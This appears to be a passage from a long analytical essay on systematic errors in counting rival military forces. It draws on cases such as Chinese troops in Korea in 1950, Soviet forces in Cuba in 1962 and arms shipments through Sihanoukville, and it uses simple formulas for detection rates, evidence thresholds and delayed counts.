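Other sources were weak too. Cohen notes in *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950* that the Chinese had no radios below the level of a regiment, so the Americans had few transmissions to intercept. The Americans had let their photographic reconnaissance run down after 1945, and the air force was using most of what remained to find bombing targets. The Eighth Army, the main American force in the west, received three or four photographic reports a day, and often fewer. More flights would probably have found more trucks, but not many more of the soldiers, who often spent the day in Korean villages, where the villagers could easily see them. American Marines in the east questioned villagers and considered their information far more valuable than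 reports from Marine patrols, while the Eighth Army relied heavily on prisoners.

The prisoners were very good sources. By 23 November the Eighth Army had captured 96 Chinese soldiers, who came from six armies with a total of 18 divisions. These were exactly the six armies that had crossed in October. The analysts left most of these armies' soldiers out of their estimate when they converted unit names into troop numbers.

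The Eighth Army's intelligence staff underestimated the Chinese forces in Korea partly because the Chinese had given their units misleading code names. The "54th Unit" was the 38th Army, and a "battalion" of such a unit was a full division. Prisoners explained this, but the staff first described the units as token forces. By 5 November 1950 the staff had accepted three of them as divisions, with 27,000 men in total, but they were armies with about 90,000.

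Analysts also suspected that the prisoners belonged to small detachments. In a memorandum to President Truman on 1 November, quoted in an internal CIA study (1955), the CIA estimated that 15,000 to 20,000 Chinese troops were in Korea and stated that their parent units were still in Manchuria, the Chinese region across the Yalu. MacArthur's intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, thought that each division identified had probably sent only a battalion. On that assumption, identifying a new division adds several hundred men to the estimate instead of 10,000.

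By the middle of November MacArthur's headquarters had settled on 12 divisions. It considered eight of them to be in contact with UN forces, two probably in contact, and two possibly in Korea but not yet in contact. The Army in Washington credited each division with 6,300 men. With that figure, the published range is easy to reconstruct:

8 × 6,300 = 50,400, minus 5,549 casualties = 44,851

12 × 6,300 = 75,600, minus 5,549 casualties = 70,051

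The official history gives the casualties as approximately 5,500 and the higher starting figure as 76,600, which is probably a misprint for 75,600. If this reconstruction is right, the range reflected only doubts about four divisions that the Americans had already identified. It made no allowance for divisions that they hadn't met. Before the deduction for casualties, the upper figure had an error ratio of:

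r = (12 / 30) × (6,300 / 10,000) = 0.4 × 0.63 = 0.25

Most of the missing divisions had crossed in November. The Americans counted 12 of the 18 divisions that had crossed in October, but none of the 12 that crossed in November and took up positions in the eastern mountains. The only sign of those 12 was two deserters whom the Marines picked up on 23 November. They said their division had crossed the Yalu ten days earlier, and it came from a Chinese field army that had spent the summer near Shanghai. If they were telling the truth, a new group of armies might have arrived. X Corps, the American force in that sector, still believed it faced one or two Chinese divisions at most.

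| Date in 1950 | American estimate | Chinese troops in Korea | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November | 15,000–20,000 | about 180,000 | 0.08–0.11 |
| 8 November | 76,800 | 180,000–300,000 | 0.26–0.43 |
| 19–24 November | 44,851–70,051 | about 300,000 | 0.15–0.23 |
| 30 November | nearly 210,000 | about 300,000 | 0.7 |

The American estimate of Chinese troops fell in mid-November, while up to 120,000 more were arriving. The Chinese had broken off their first attack around 6 November and withdrawn into the hills. The Americans detected Chinese soldiers almost entirely by fighting them, so they had little new to count once the fighting stopped. The Chinese attacked again within days of MacArthur's offensive. Cohen reports that MacArthur's headquarters then tripled its estimate in five days, but the new figure was still about 90,000 too low.

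The same headquarters had a much better count of the troops in Manchuria. It estimated that China had 116,000 regular soldiers there in July, 217,000 in early August and at least 415,000 by early November. The official history puts the real concentration at more than 400,000 by mid-October. (*Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose, 2001) gives the estimate for 3 November as 498,000, but the page of the official history that it cites has 415,000.) These men had come from all over China, and Chinese Nationalist agents and foreign residents could report on their movements. By November many of the 415,000 were probably already in Korea. If so, the Americans had the size of the whole force about right but wrongly placed most of it in Manchuria.

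Rose also describes an intercepted Chinese order for 30,000 maps of Korea. American military intelligence calculated that this was enough for 30 divisions, exactly the number China sent. Marching at night didn't hide the order, but the Americans couldn't tell from it whether the divisions had crossed the river. They already knew of the order when they were still estimating 34,000 men.

### Cuba, October 1962

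In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba, and an army to protect them. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. On 24 October, 41,902 of a planned 45,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris, 2012), a tally of the nuclear weapons on both sides.

American analysts thought there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet troops in Cuba. They seem to have relied mostly on how many passengers each ship could carry. In early August, for example, they noted that five passenger ships with room for about 3,000 people had reached Cuba, and they did not believe any combat troops were aboard. But the Soviet army also packed soldiers into the holds of cargo ships, where they spent the day under closed hatches and came up for air in small groups at night. In Cuba, many of them wore civilian clothes. Norris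 puts the real force at four times the American estimate, which implies an estimate of about 10,000 rather than 6,000 to 8,000. By either estimate, the Americans had accounted for less than a quarter of the men.

They did far better with the missiles:

| In Cuba, October 1962 | American figure | Actual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers for medium-range missiles | 24 | 24 | 1.0 |
| Medium-range missiles | 33 photographed | 42 | 0.79 |
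| Soviet troops | 6,000–10,000 | 41,902 | 0.14–0.24 |
| Nuclear warheads | 0 confirmed | 158 | 0 |

The Americans got their best count of the missiles, the weapons that worried them most, because missiles are large and the Soviets did little to hide them. CIA's *Khrushchev's Miscalculated Risk* (1964), a retrospective study, found that the Soviets had not camouflaged the missiles before the crisis, even though they had known since 1960 what American spy planes could photograph. It concluded that Soviet leaders probably didn't expect the United States to respond with force.

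US intelligence never found a nuclear warhead in Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis. According to Norris, the cargo ship *Indigirka* brought 90 on 4 October and the *Aleksandrovsk* another 68 on 23 October. Of the 158, 36 were for the medium-range missiles, and 24 stayed on the *Aleksandrovsk* because the longer-range missiles they were meant for never arrived. The other 98 were for shorter-range weapons that Soviet troops could have used against an invasion: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna battlefield rockets and six bombs for aircraft.

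An intelligence evaluation of 28 October in the records of the State Department (1962) reported no direct knowledge of warheads in Cuba but called it prudent to assume that the missiles had them. More than a year later, the CIA study still found the evidence too ambiguous to determine whether warheads had been there. Assuming that the missiles had warheads made sense in planning for the 24 launchers in the photographs, but it couldn't account for 80 warheads for a weapon that the analysts had failed to identify.

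Coleman (2007), in *The Missiles of November, December, January, February*, explains that the Americans counted about 150 cruise missiles in Cuba, which was fairly accurate, but mistook them all for a coastal defence type with conventional warheads. Some were a different type, the FKR, which carried nuclear warheads. Most of the missiles were still in crates. The State Department's *Report prepared for the Executive Committee, February 5*, written in 1963 for President Kennedy's crisis advisers, listed 115 crated missiles at three places and inferred that the Soviets had planned about 15 more coastal defence sites.

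The detection rate therefore has two parts, the chance of seeing a unit and the chance of recognising it:

p = p(seen) × p(recognised if seen)

For the nuclear cruise missiles, the first part was probably close to 1 and the second was 0, so p was 0, and more photographs of the crates would not have changed that.

Better photographs did help with the Lunas, at least at first. Refugees had reported the rockets, but analysts couldn't find them in pictures taken from high altitude. Low-level flights began on 23 October, and two days later one of them photographed a launcher. The Soviets had been parking the rockets in the open, but they responded to the flights by hiding them. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later said the administration had never believed there were tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. Coleman disputes this. Kennedy's advisers learned of the launcher on 26 October,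 and military planners then revised their invasion plans in case the Soviets used nuclear weapons against the troops.

The Americans soon raised their estimate of Soviet troops. The February 1963 report gave 17,000 still in Cuba and another 5,000 to 6,000 who had left with the missiles, implying an October total of 22,000 to 23,000. That was a big improvement, but still only 53–55% of the real number. The report broke the 17,000 down by weapon, including 3,500 men for the anti-aircraft missiles, 900 for the fighter aircraft and 5,000 for the armoured groups. Analysts had apparently switched from counting passengers to counting equipment and working out how many men it needed. Equipment is easier to see than soldiers in civilian clothes, but this method can easily miss men who don't operate anything visible.

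A few politicians thought the official figure was far too low. Time's *Cuba Building Up Again* reports that Senator Strom Thurmond put the number of Soviet troops at 30,000 to 40,000, which the Defense Department sharply denied. If 41,902 had been there in October and no more than 6,000 had left, about 36,000 remained, so Thurmond was probably right. But he also claimed that 100 to 200 ballistic missiles were still on the island, when only 42 had ever arrived, so officials had good reason to doubt his sources.

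Departures are as hard to count as arrivals. In October 1963, *Memorandum from General Carroll to McNamara, October 24* reported that at least 13,000 and probably closer to 16,000 Soviet military personnel had left Cuba over the past year. Subtracting them from the official total leaves 6,000 to 10,000 men on the island, but the real total leaves 26,000 to 29,000, unless thousands more left undetected.

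### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons and then greatly expanded its own programme. It ran much of the work through Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation that also made vaccines and other medical products.

Western satellites could photograph Biopreparat's buildings, but as with the crated missiles in Cuba, it was hard to recognize what was inside. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and the building around it looks the same from above either way. Western governments suspected several military sites, especially after anthrax escaped from one in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. They knew much less about what the civilian institutes were doing.

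Western governments learned about the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from defectors. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a far larger programme than those governments had imagined. In 1992 Biopreparat's former deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov, left for the United States, where he took the name Ken Alibek. He later put the organisation's workforce at more than 30,000. Specialists dispute parts of his account, but President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had existed.

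Even a visit could be inconclusive. When British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they saw equipment that looked far too large for the stated purpose, but their hosts offered a peaceful explanation for it.

An error ratio is hard to give for Soviet biological weapons. Many biological agents don't keep well, so the Soviet Union relied heavily on factories that could produce them quickly in a crisis. Even a perfect count of the weapons in storage would therefore have understated the threat.

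Uncertainty about what a building or machine is for can also lead analysts to overcount. In 2003 American analysts decided that two trailers found in Iraq were mobile germ factories. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen to fill balloons.

### Decoys and boasts

A government can also deceive its rivals into counting too many weapons. Suppose it puts out D decoys, and each has a probability f of passing for the real thing. Then:

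expected count = N × p + D × f

The count will be too high only if the successful decoys outnumber the real units that the analysts missed. If there are 100 real units and the detection rate is 0.4, the analysts miss 60, so it would take more than 60 successful decoys to make the count too high.

A country can deceive others into overestimating its forces. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies invented an army group in south-east England, using dummy landing craft, fake radio traffic and false reports from double agents. German intelligence credited them with many more divisions than they had. At a Moscow air show in 1955, the Soviet air force reportedly flew the same heavy bombers past more than once, and American estimates of the bomber force rose.

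Whether a government hides its forces or exaggerates them depends on what it wants its rival to do. A government that wants to deter an attack needs its rival to know about its forces, and it gains if the rival overestimates them. A government will try to look weaker than it is if it plans a surprise attack, is breaking a treaty or fears that somebody will bomb its weapons before they are ready. In 1944 the Allies did both at once, exaggerating the threat to Calais so that the Germans would keep troops away from Normandy.

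Within weeks, China switched from trying to deter the Americans to hiding its strength from them. On 3 October 1950 its foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would fight if American troops entered North Korea. The build-up in Manchuria made the threat more credible, so China had some reason to let the Americans see it. Once the Americans advanced anyway, China gained from secrecy. Its commander, Peng Dehuai, later described the tactic as "purposely showing ourselves to be weak" to lure the enemy in.

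The secrecy in Cuba is harder to explain as deterrence. More than 40,000 troops with nuclear weapons might well have deterred an American invasion, but only if the Americans had known about them. Instead, American generals kept preparing to invade. Khrushchev seems to have wanted secrecy only until the missiles were ready, when he meant to announce them.

Khrushchev had long boasted about his intercontinental missiles. According to Norris, the CIA estimated in mid-1962 that the Soviet Union had 60 to 65 of them, but even in October the Soviets had only about 42. That year, American intelligence overestimated the missile force Khrushchev boasted about by roughly half and missed more than three-quarters of the troops he was hiding. His boasts were probably not the only reason for the high missile estimate, which was also left over from the much larger forecasts of the missile gap.

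Decoys are usually harder to maintain than concealment. A rubber tank may fool a camera, but it gives off no engine heat and sends no radio messages, so a rival with several kinds of sensor can often expose it. Soldiers who walk at night and don't use radios can evade several sensors at once with hardly any equipment.

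## Rules about what evidence counts

An estimate leaves out any cargo that nobody saw. It may also leave out cargoes that somebody saw and reported, because analysts usually require a certain standard of proof before they add a quantity to the total. This threshold can make the total far too low even when the analysts judge every report correctly.

Suppose ten ships dock at a rival's port, and the evidence gives each one a 60% chance of carrying 1,000 tons of arms and a 40% chance of carrying none. The analysts count only cargoes that they think are at least 80% likely to be arms. No ship qualifies, so their total is zero. The expected total, which is the average over all the ways things could turn out, is:

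10 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 6,000 tons

If each of ten ships has a 60 percent chance of having carried arms, analysts are right not to state that any particular ship did, since they would be wrong four times in ten. But if the ships are independent of each other, the chance that none of them carried arms is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in ten thousand, so an estimate that leaves out all ten is almost certainly too low.

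A threshold can also make the total too high. If the analysts count everything that is more likely than not, all ten ships qualify and the total is 10,000 tons, which is 4,000 above the expected figure. For cargoes of x tons, each with a probability p of being arms:

counted total − expected total = (sum of (1 − p)x for cargoes counted) − (sum of px for cargoes left out)

Whether an estimate is too high or too low depends on how much of the expected tonnage comes from reports that fall below the threshold for evidence. Secret shipments tend to produce many weak reports and few strong ones, so a strict threshold usually leaves out too much of the tonnage.

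### Sihanoukville, 1966–1970

The CIA and the American military command in Vietnam (MACV) argued for years about how many weapons were reaching Communist forces through neutral Cambodia. Everyone knew about the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths from North Vietnam through Laos, but the two disagreed about Sihanoukville, a Cambodian port where Chinese ships might be landing arms for trucks to carry to the South Vietnamese border. In *Cambodia's Role in Shipping Arms to Communist Forces in South Vietnam, 1966–70*, Mobley (2024) points out that the answer could affect whether the United States extended the war to Cambodia and whether it kept bombing Laos.

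The CIA had good reason to be sceptical at first. *Good Questions, Wrong Answers* (Ahern, 2004), a CIA history of the dispute, found that agents began reporting arms traffic through the port two years before there was any. The CIA (1966) judged in a May memorandum that Cambodia's part in supplying arms "must be small", which was true at the time. That December a Chinese freighter, the *He Ping*, landed 1,060 tons of military cargo. The next year, a national estimate, *SNIE 57-67*, still mentioned only "small quantities" of smuggled arms.

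CIA's *Cambodia's Role in the Movement of Arms and Ammunition* (July 1968) shows how the threshold worked. For 1967 it listed 450 tons of small arms and ammunition from China as identified deliveries. Three Chinese ships had also brought about 4,000 tons of "unidentified cargo", which might have included military items, but the memorandum gave no figure for how much. The real total for the year was about 6,200 tons of military supplies. Treating all the unidentified cargo as arms would also have been a mistake, because one of the three ships, the *Jining*, turned out to have brought the Communists only food.

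In late 1968 a team from Washington, led by the CIA's James Graham, went to Saigon to settle the dispute between the CIA and MACV. It found that the two had essentially the same reports but disagreed about how to evaluate them, which makes the dispute an unusually good test of the rules each side used. The team's report, CIA's *Cambodian Involvement in the Supply of Arms and Ammunition to Communist Forces* (1968), gave a minimum of 1,600–1,700 tons over 21 months. It called this "almost certainly low" and said "possible" cargoes might bring the total to 7,000–8,000 tons. MACV's figure was over 13,000 tons.

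In 1970 the CIA obtained 12,000 pages of Cambodian records and could check the estimates:

| Date of estimate | CIA | MACV | Cambodian records | CIA ratio | MACV ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1968, minimum | 1,600–1,700 | – | about 14,800 | 0.11 | – |
| December 1968, with "possible" cargoes | 7,000–8,000 | over 13,000 | about 14,800 | 0.47–0.54 | 0.88 |
| Mid-1970 | 7,100 | 17,800 | about 21,000 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

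The 14,800 tons covers all the military cargo in the records up to August 1968, assuming that the 21 months began with the *He Ping*. The mid-1970 figures cover weapons, ammunition and similar stores delivered between December 1966 and April 1969.

In December 1968 the CIA's minimum estimate was about nine times too low. Counting every "possible" cargo in full would have raised it by a factor of 4.5, to about half the true amount. An expected total that counted half the possible tonnage would have been about 4,600 tons, less than a third of the true amount. So the threshold explains much of the error, but the CIA's analysts had also set their probabilities and quantities too low.

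### Judging agents one at a time

Analysts in the CIA's Office of Economic Research examined each agent report separately, asking whether the source was genuine, whether he could have known what he claimed, and whether the claim was plausible. Many reports deserved to be rejected. In October 1968 an agent passed on a French port adviser's claim that 20,000 tons of munitions had come through since early July, but the true figure for all of 1968 was about 7,500 tons. One analyst remembered a case officer in Saigon who had believed an agent's story that the Viet Cong, the Communist guerrillas, were using a Soviet machine to tunnel under Bien Hoa air base.

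Better sources appeared from late 1968, but they contradicted each other. According to Ahern, a young Chinese informant reported that the two ships of early 1969 had unloaded 9,300 tons of munitions. An agent who bought supplies for the Cambodian army and had copies of shipping documents reported about half that. The analysts accepted neither figure as final but found the lower one easier to reconcile with their other assumptions. The ships had carried about 6,800 tons of military supplies, so the average of the two reports was very close to the actual amount.

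The analysts trusted a Hong Kong shipping owner even less. He claimed to be a business partner of Lon Nol, the Cambodian general, and insisted that China had delivered at least 26,000 tons of munitions by the spring of 1969. He also said that Cambodia, which normally exported rice, was about to run short of it. The analysts thought this absurd because the country had just had its best harvest in years, but three months later it had to import rice. His figure was too high for munitions but close to the total for all the supplies China sent, including food.

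Some of the objections were mistakes. Analysts doubted one source because they believed no ship was called the *Hang Chow*. The name was an older spelling of *Hang Zhou*, a freighter that the CIA had named in its own memorandum of July 1968.

MACV used the number of reports as evidence. In a message of December 1968, its commander, General Creighton Abrams, cited 29 reports of Communist personnel unloading arms from Cambodian army vehicles and another 33 of arms reaching the border areas. In May 1968, MACV's intelligence centre had admitted that most of its sources were low-level and that some had made things up, although the command also claimed to have two independent, reliable ones.

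Counting reports can be sound if they are independent. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that arms are passing through a port, and they are twice as likely to receive each report if this is true as if it is false. One report raises the chance to 18%, and five independent reports raise it to 78%. Analysts who judge each of the five separately and discard it as unconvincing will still be at 10%. The gain from counting disappears if all five reports repeat one rumour.

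MACV's total was much better than its account of the individual ships. As Mobley describes, it mistook some grain shipments for arms, misjudged the tonnage on others in both directions, and assigned to the Communists some deliveries that were meant entirely for Cambodia's own army. Abrams reported 11 probable arms shipments totalling more than 13,000 tons. The records show only seven Chinese military deliveries for the Communists by then, with about 14,800 tons between them. MACV had therefore counted too many ships and put too little on each:

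r = (11 / 7) × (1,180 / 2,110) = 1.57 × 0.56 = 0.88

Jack Smith, who ran the CIA's analytical side, later wrote that MACV's analysts had been embarrassed to admit to him how poor their reports were. He thought they had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. His criticism has some merit, because MACV's errors happened to cancel out. At another port, the same method could easily have given a total that was far too high.

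### A stricter test for the sea than for the land

The CIA's scrutiny of agents would have done less damage if it had treated its own preferred theory the same way. It believed that most arms for the southern half of South Vietnam came overland through Laos. There was good evidence of trucks reaching southern Laos, but very little about arms continuing south from there. In December 1968 the evidence looked roughly like this:

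| | Sihanoukville | Overland, south of the Laotian border area |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of arms moving | Many, of mixed quality | A few |
| Documents | Some shipping papers | None to speak of |
| Indirect evidence | Signs of Cambodian army involvement | Better trails, and troops using them |
| Assumed attitude of North Vietnam | Unwilling to depend on it | Preferred it |
| The Graham team's judgement | Quantity unknown | The "basic channel" |

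The CIA admitted in its report that it had no "positive proof" that any one route carried most of the arms. It still concluded that most came overland, though one team member dissented. It also complained, fairly, that MACV took the lack of reports from the trail as proof that nothing was moving there. But the CIA made the opposite mistake by treating the trail's capacity as evidence that the North Vietnamese were using it. The records later showed that only about 850 tons of arms had reached the Cambodian border bases overland between 1966 and 1968, in four shipments.

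Much of the CIA's confidence came from the assumption that Hanoi, the North Vietnamese government, was unlikely to rely on the port because Cambodia's ruler, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, was unpredictable and could close it whenever he liked. Ahern considers this argument invalid on its face. Hanoi still had the trail, so it could use the port for as long as it stayed open and lose little if it closed. When Lon Nol overthrew Sihanouk in March 1970 and stopped the traffic, the North Vietnamese moved their supplies back to the trail.

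As evidence for the port accumulated, the analysts kept their conclusion by changing what it meant. They had called the overland route "primary", which most readers would take to mean that it carried more. In a June 1969 memorandum for Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, the CIA said it couldn't quantify the flow on either route. It now called the overland route primary because of the importance it thought Hanoi attached to it, a claim that no shipping document could have disproved.

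In September 1969 CIA's *Cambodian Problem* found corroborating evidence that China and Cambodia had agreed to send munitions to the Communists through the port, but it did not establish the types or quantities. One CIA study that month used a figure of 21,000 tons, which was about right. The agency then reviewed the whole question in two ways, both of which favoured the existing view. It asked a group of sceptics to argue against the overland theory, but this put the burden of proof on them, and they had no new facts. It also commissioned a fresh shipping estimate from an officer who had never worked on Cambodia, hoping he would be objective. He used a model of how fast the port could unload ships, and in December he confirmed 5,700 tons of arms and listed another 4,100 tons of military supplies as probable.

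A later CIA inquiry found that its analysts had used this unloading rate wherever the evidence conflicted, and that it was the main cause of the low estimates. George Carver, the CIA director's adviser on Vietnam, called the port model logically impeccable but said it had little to do with reality. The analysts had demanded much more proof before accepting reports from people who had seen the trucks than before accepting a calculation.

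### The records and the reviews

Les Kosem, a Cambodian officer in the new Phnom Penh government, had managed much of the traffic and kept the paperwork at home, and CIA analysts photographed it. In *A New Estimate of Communist Supplies Delivered Through Sihanoukville*, Holdridge (1970) told Kissinger in September that at least 22,000 tons of military equipment had come through the port. The CIA had estimated about 11,800 tons that March. Some analysts found the records hard to believe at first, and one suggested treating them "with reserve". Ahern notes that they wanted a kind of supporting evidence they had never required for the overland route.

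The CIA's final count was 21,600 tons of military supplies, including about 21,000 tons of arms, ammunition and related stores. According to *The Sihanoukville Route*, a CIA study in Holdridge (1971), analysts could trace 85% of the military deliveries to Communist bases along the border. The weapons and ammunition itemised in the study add up to only 19,000 tons, so the arms total depends slightly on what counts as arms. A Vietnamese official history that Ahern cites gives 21,400 tons of supplies, which is good independent support for the CIA's count.

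In July 1970, before the full records had arrived, Nixon angrily told his intelligence advisory board that the record on Sihanoukville was "one of the worst records ever compiled by the intelligence community", according to Foreign Relations of the United States' *Record of President's Meeting with the Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board* (1970). The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting adds that he suspected analysts of deliberately playing down the port. The board investigated, and Kissinger summarised its findings as failures of both collection and analysis, for which he held the CIA mainly responsible. The CIA's inquiry accepted that its analysts had confused what Hanoi could do on the trail with what Hanoi was doing.

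Ahern found no sign of deliberate falsification at the CIA, but he did find pressure to support the overland theory. Its leading advocate was a senior manager with an excellent record on Vietnam, and junior analysts were reluctant to contradict him. At least one member of the Graham team thought his job was to support the theory, partly because he feared that the military wanted to attack Cambodia.

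Smith defended the CIA, arguing that it had made the best judgement it could and had changed its mind when better evidence came. The CIA had warned that its minimum was too low and had said repeatedly that nobody could calculate the tonnage reliably. Ahern accepts part of this defence. He thinks even the evidence of early 1970 did not justify as much confidence in the port as the CIA had placed in the trail. At least three analysts had urged their colleagues to treat the question as open, which was probably the best answer available before the records arrived.

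### The enemy-strength dispute of 1967

A year before the Graham mission, the CIA and MACV had the opposite disagreement. MACV put the number of enemy forces in South Vietnam at 292,000 in May 1967. The CIA thought the number was probably about 500,000, and one of its analysts, Sam Adams, had argued for 600,000.

MACV and the CIA were fairly close on the number of regular troops but disagreed about the irregulars, who included guerrillas, part-time village militia and groups called assault youth. According to the CIA history *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, MACV kept its count of irregulars at 112,760 for over a year and a half. Captured documents led the CIA's estimators to believe there had been about 200,000 at the beginning of 1965 and 250,000–300,000 by the end of 1966.

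In September 1967 Carver led a team to Saigon to negotiate. He cabled home that MACV's officers were stonewalling, apparently under orders to keep the total below 300,000. After three days he gave in. The agreed estimate counted 249,000 troops and guerrillas, listed 85,000 political cadres separately, and gave no number for the self-defence militia and similar groups.

Here the threshold was a definition that excluded the militia. MACV's officers argued that the militia were hard to classify, that the evidence on them was poor and that they had little military value. An estimate can reasonably exclude people for any of these reasons, but readers of the total will treat the missing category as zero. The two agreed figures add up to 334,000, so if the CIA's 500,000 was right, the count left out about 166,000 people who were still in South Vietnam. The published number of troops also appeared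 to fall from about 290,000 to under 250,000, mainly because the rules for who belonged on the list had changed.

Politics strongly influenced the count. Robert Komer, who ran the American pacification programme in Vietnam, told Carver that counting the irregulars would give "a politically unacceptable total over 400,000". Abrams, then the deputy commander, warned that reporters would draw gloomy conclusions from a higher figure. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who led MACV's count, privately told a CIA colleague that he agreed with the figure of 500,000 but couldn't accept it.

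Carver kept defending the compromise, arguing that the Communists' failure to follow up their Tet Offensive of early 1968 showed that the agreed figures had been about right. Smith thought the CIA's higher number rested on weak evidence. There are no records like Les Kosem's to settle the dispute, so an error ratio would be mostly guesswork. But Hawkins and his former superior, General Joseph McChristian, later testified in a 1984–85 libel case over the dispute that the 300,000 limit had been artificial. The historian Moïse says the case released a huge amount of information about American intelligence.

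The CIA thought MACV's 1967 estimate of enemy troops was much too low, but MACV's 1968 estimate of the tonnage of arms moving through Cambodia was much closer to the truth than the CIA's. Neither organisation was consistently the more cautious. Both of MACV's figures also suited it, because fewer enemy troops implied progress in the war and more arms through Cambodia strengthened the case for attacking the bases there.

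### Separate tallies and an expected total

An estimate can keep a strict standard of proof without losing the doubtful cargoes if it lists them separately. The CIA's position in December 1969 makes a useful example. It had 5,700 tons confirmed and 4,100 probable, and the 21,000-ton estimate implied another 11,200 tons that its analysts doubted. The probabilities below are invented, and official standards now exist for putting such confidence into words:

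| | Tons | Probability | Expected tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,700 | 95% | 5,400 |
| Probable | 4,100 | 75% | 3,100 |
| Possible | 11,200 | 30% | 3,400 |
| Total | 21,000 | | 11,900 |

The confirmed tonnage is 27% of the real figure and the expected total is 57%, even though the analysts in this example still think the high estimate is probably wrong. A general who reads the whole table also learns that 21,000 tons is a serious possibility.

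The expected total shouldn't replace the separate lines. The existence of the 11,200 doubtful tons depended largely on whether the analysts were right about the port's capacity and a few disputed sources, so most of those tons were likely to exist or not exist together. In that case the true total is probably near either 8,500 or 20,000 tons, and the expected total of 11,900 is one of the less likely results. Similarly, if one secret agreement covers all ten ships at 60%, their expected total is still 6,000 tons, but there is a 40% chance of nothing and a 60% chance of 10,000 tons.

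The same table works for categories of people. In 1967, readers would have learned much more from a wide range for irregulars, such as 100,000 to 300,000, than from a blank entry. A note could have explained that many of them were part-time militia.

Separate tallies can't correct biased probabilities. To correct the bias, analysts need to apply the same test to each hypothesis, and one way is to swap the evidence between hypotheses. Suppose the Graham team had known that Sihanoukville had good docks and that Communist soldiers sometimes passed through it, but had only a few reports of arms there. It is hard to imagine the team calling the port the basic channel on that evidence, yet it had little more for the trail south of Laos.

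## Growth, delay and assumed need

Even a perfect count describes a stockpile as it was when the evidence was collected. After a satellite photographs a depot, analysts have to study the pictures and agencies have to agree on a figure before it is published. If the rival keeps adding weapons in the meantime, the published figure will be too low.

Suppose the stockpile doubles every T months, the evidence is τ months old, and analysts report the old quantity as if it were current. The stockpile has doubled τ/T times since then, so the error ratio is:

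r = 2^(−τ/T)

If a stockpile doubles every 12 months and the evidence is 9 months old, the ratio of the observed stockpile to the current one is r = 2^(−0.75) = 0.59. If the rival now has 1,000 missiles, the analysts photographed about 590.

| Age of evidence | Stockpile doubles every 12 months | Doubles every 36 months | Stays constant | Halves every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1 | 1.19 |
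| 9 months | 0.59 | 0.84 | 1 | 1.68 |
| 18 months | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1 | 2.83 |

The delay causes no error if the stockpile is constant, because a nine-month-old count is then as accurate as a new one. If the stockpile is shrinking, the delay makes the estimate too high.

Doubling in a year is fast for weapons, though the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown at roughly that rate. Soviet ICBM launchers also grew that fast, from 340 to 720 in the year to October 1967, which implies a doubling time of about 11 months. At that pace, a count delayed by the seven months that Wohlstetter allowed for would have been 65% of the real number.

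The evidence ages further between annual reports. If it is nine months old at publication, it is 21 months old by the time the next edition comes out. For a stockpile that doubles every year, r has fallen to 0.30 by then.

Analysts can correct for the delay by multiplying the old count by 2^(τ/T), but they have to estimate T from past growth and assume that growth continued at the same rate. If the rival stopped building the day after the photographs were taken, the corrected figure in the nine-month example would be 68% too high.

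### Starting from the last figure

Analysts usually estimate a stockpile by adjusting the last published figure. Psychologists have found that people who estimate this way tend to adjust too little, an effect called anchoring.

In the best-known experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The number was irrelevant to the question, but the median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

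Professional experience doesn't seem to reduce anchoring much. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents value a real house after reading a booklet that included an asking price, which the researchers varied. Kahneman later calculated that the agents' valuations moved by 41% of the difference between the high and low asking prices, compared with 48% for business students who had never sold a house. The agents insisted that the asking price hadn't influenced them.

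People are also slow to change their minds when new evidence arrives. Ward Edwards studied this in the 1960s with bags of poker chips. One bag held 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and the other held the reverse. An experimenter picked a bag at random and drew 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight were red and four were blue. Most people thought there was a 70–80% chance that the bag was mostly red. The right answer is 97%, because each extra red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and there were four more reds than blues. Edwards estimated that people needed two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should have.

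These experiments are only a rough guide to intelligence work. Unlike the number on the wheel, last year's estimate contains real information, so analysts should give it some weight. If the new evidence is unreliable, they should move only part of the way towards it. People can also overreact, particularly to striking evidence from a small sample, and the panic after Sputnik looks more like overreaction. Still, Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who wrote a textbook on the psychology of analysis, thought anchoring was a common problem when analysts took over a subject and inherited their predecessors' figures.

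With a growing stockpile, small adjustments never catch up. Suppose analysts learn the true number every year but move their estimate only halfway towards it:

| Year | True stockpile | Estimate | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 2,750 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 5,375 | 0.67 |

If the stockpile doubles between annual estimates, and analysts each time move a fraction w of the way from their last estimate to the figure their evidence supports, the ratio r of their estimate to the true stockpile settles at 2w / (1 + w). When w is one-half, r settles at two-thirds. If their evidence is also nine months old, r settles at 0.67 × 0.59 = 0.40. The analysts then miss 60% of the stockpile, even though they have excellent sources and raise their estimate every year.

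### Pauses in construction

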